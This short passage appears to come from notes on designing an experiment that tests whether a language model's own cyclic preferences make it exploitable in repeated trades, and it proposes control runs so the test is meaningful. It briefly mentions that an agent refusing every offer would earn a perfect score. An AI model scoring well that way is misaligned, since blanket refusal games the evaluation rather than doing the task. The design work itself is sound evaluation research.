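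If a model has no reliable cycles, the researcher could describe a client with cyclic preferences and ask the model to trade for that client. This would guarantee a cycle, but it would test how memory affects the way the model follows instructions, not whether the model's own preferences make it exploitable.

Some runs should also include a real rise in one item's value or a false entry in the record. If the experiment contained only the cycle, an agent that refused every offer would get a perfect score.
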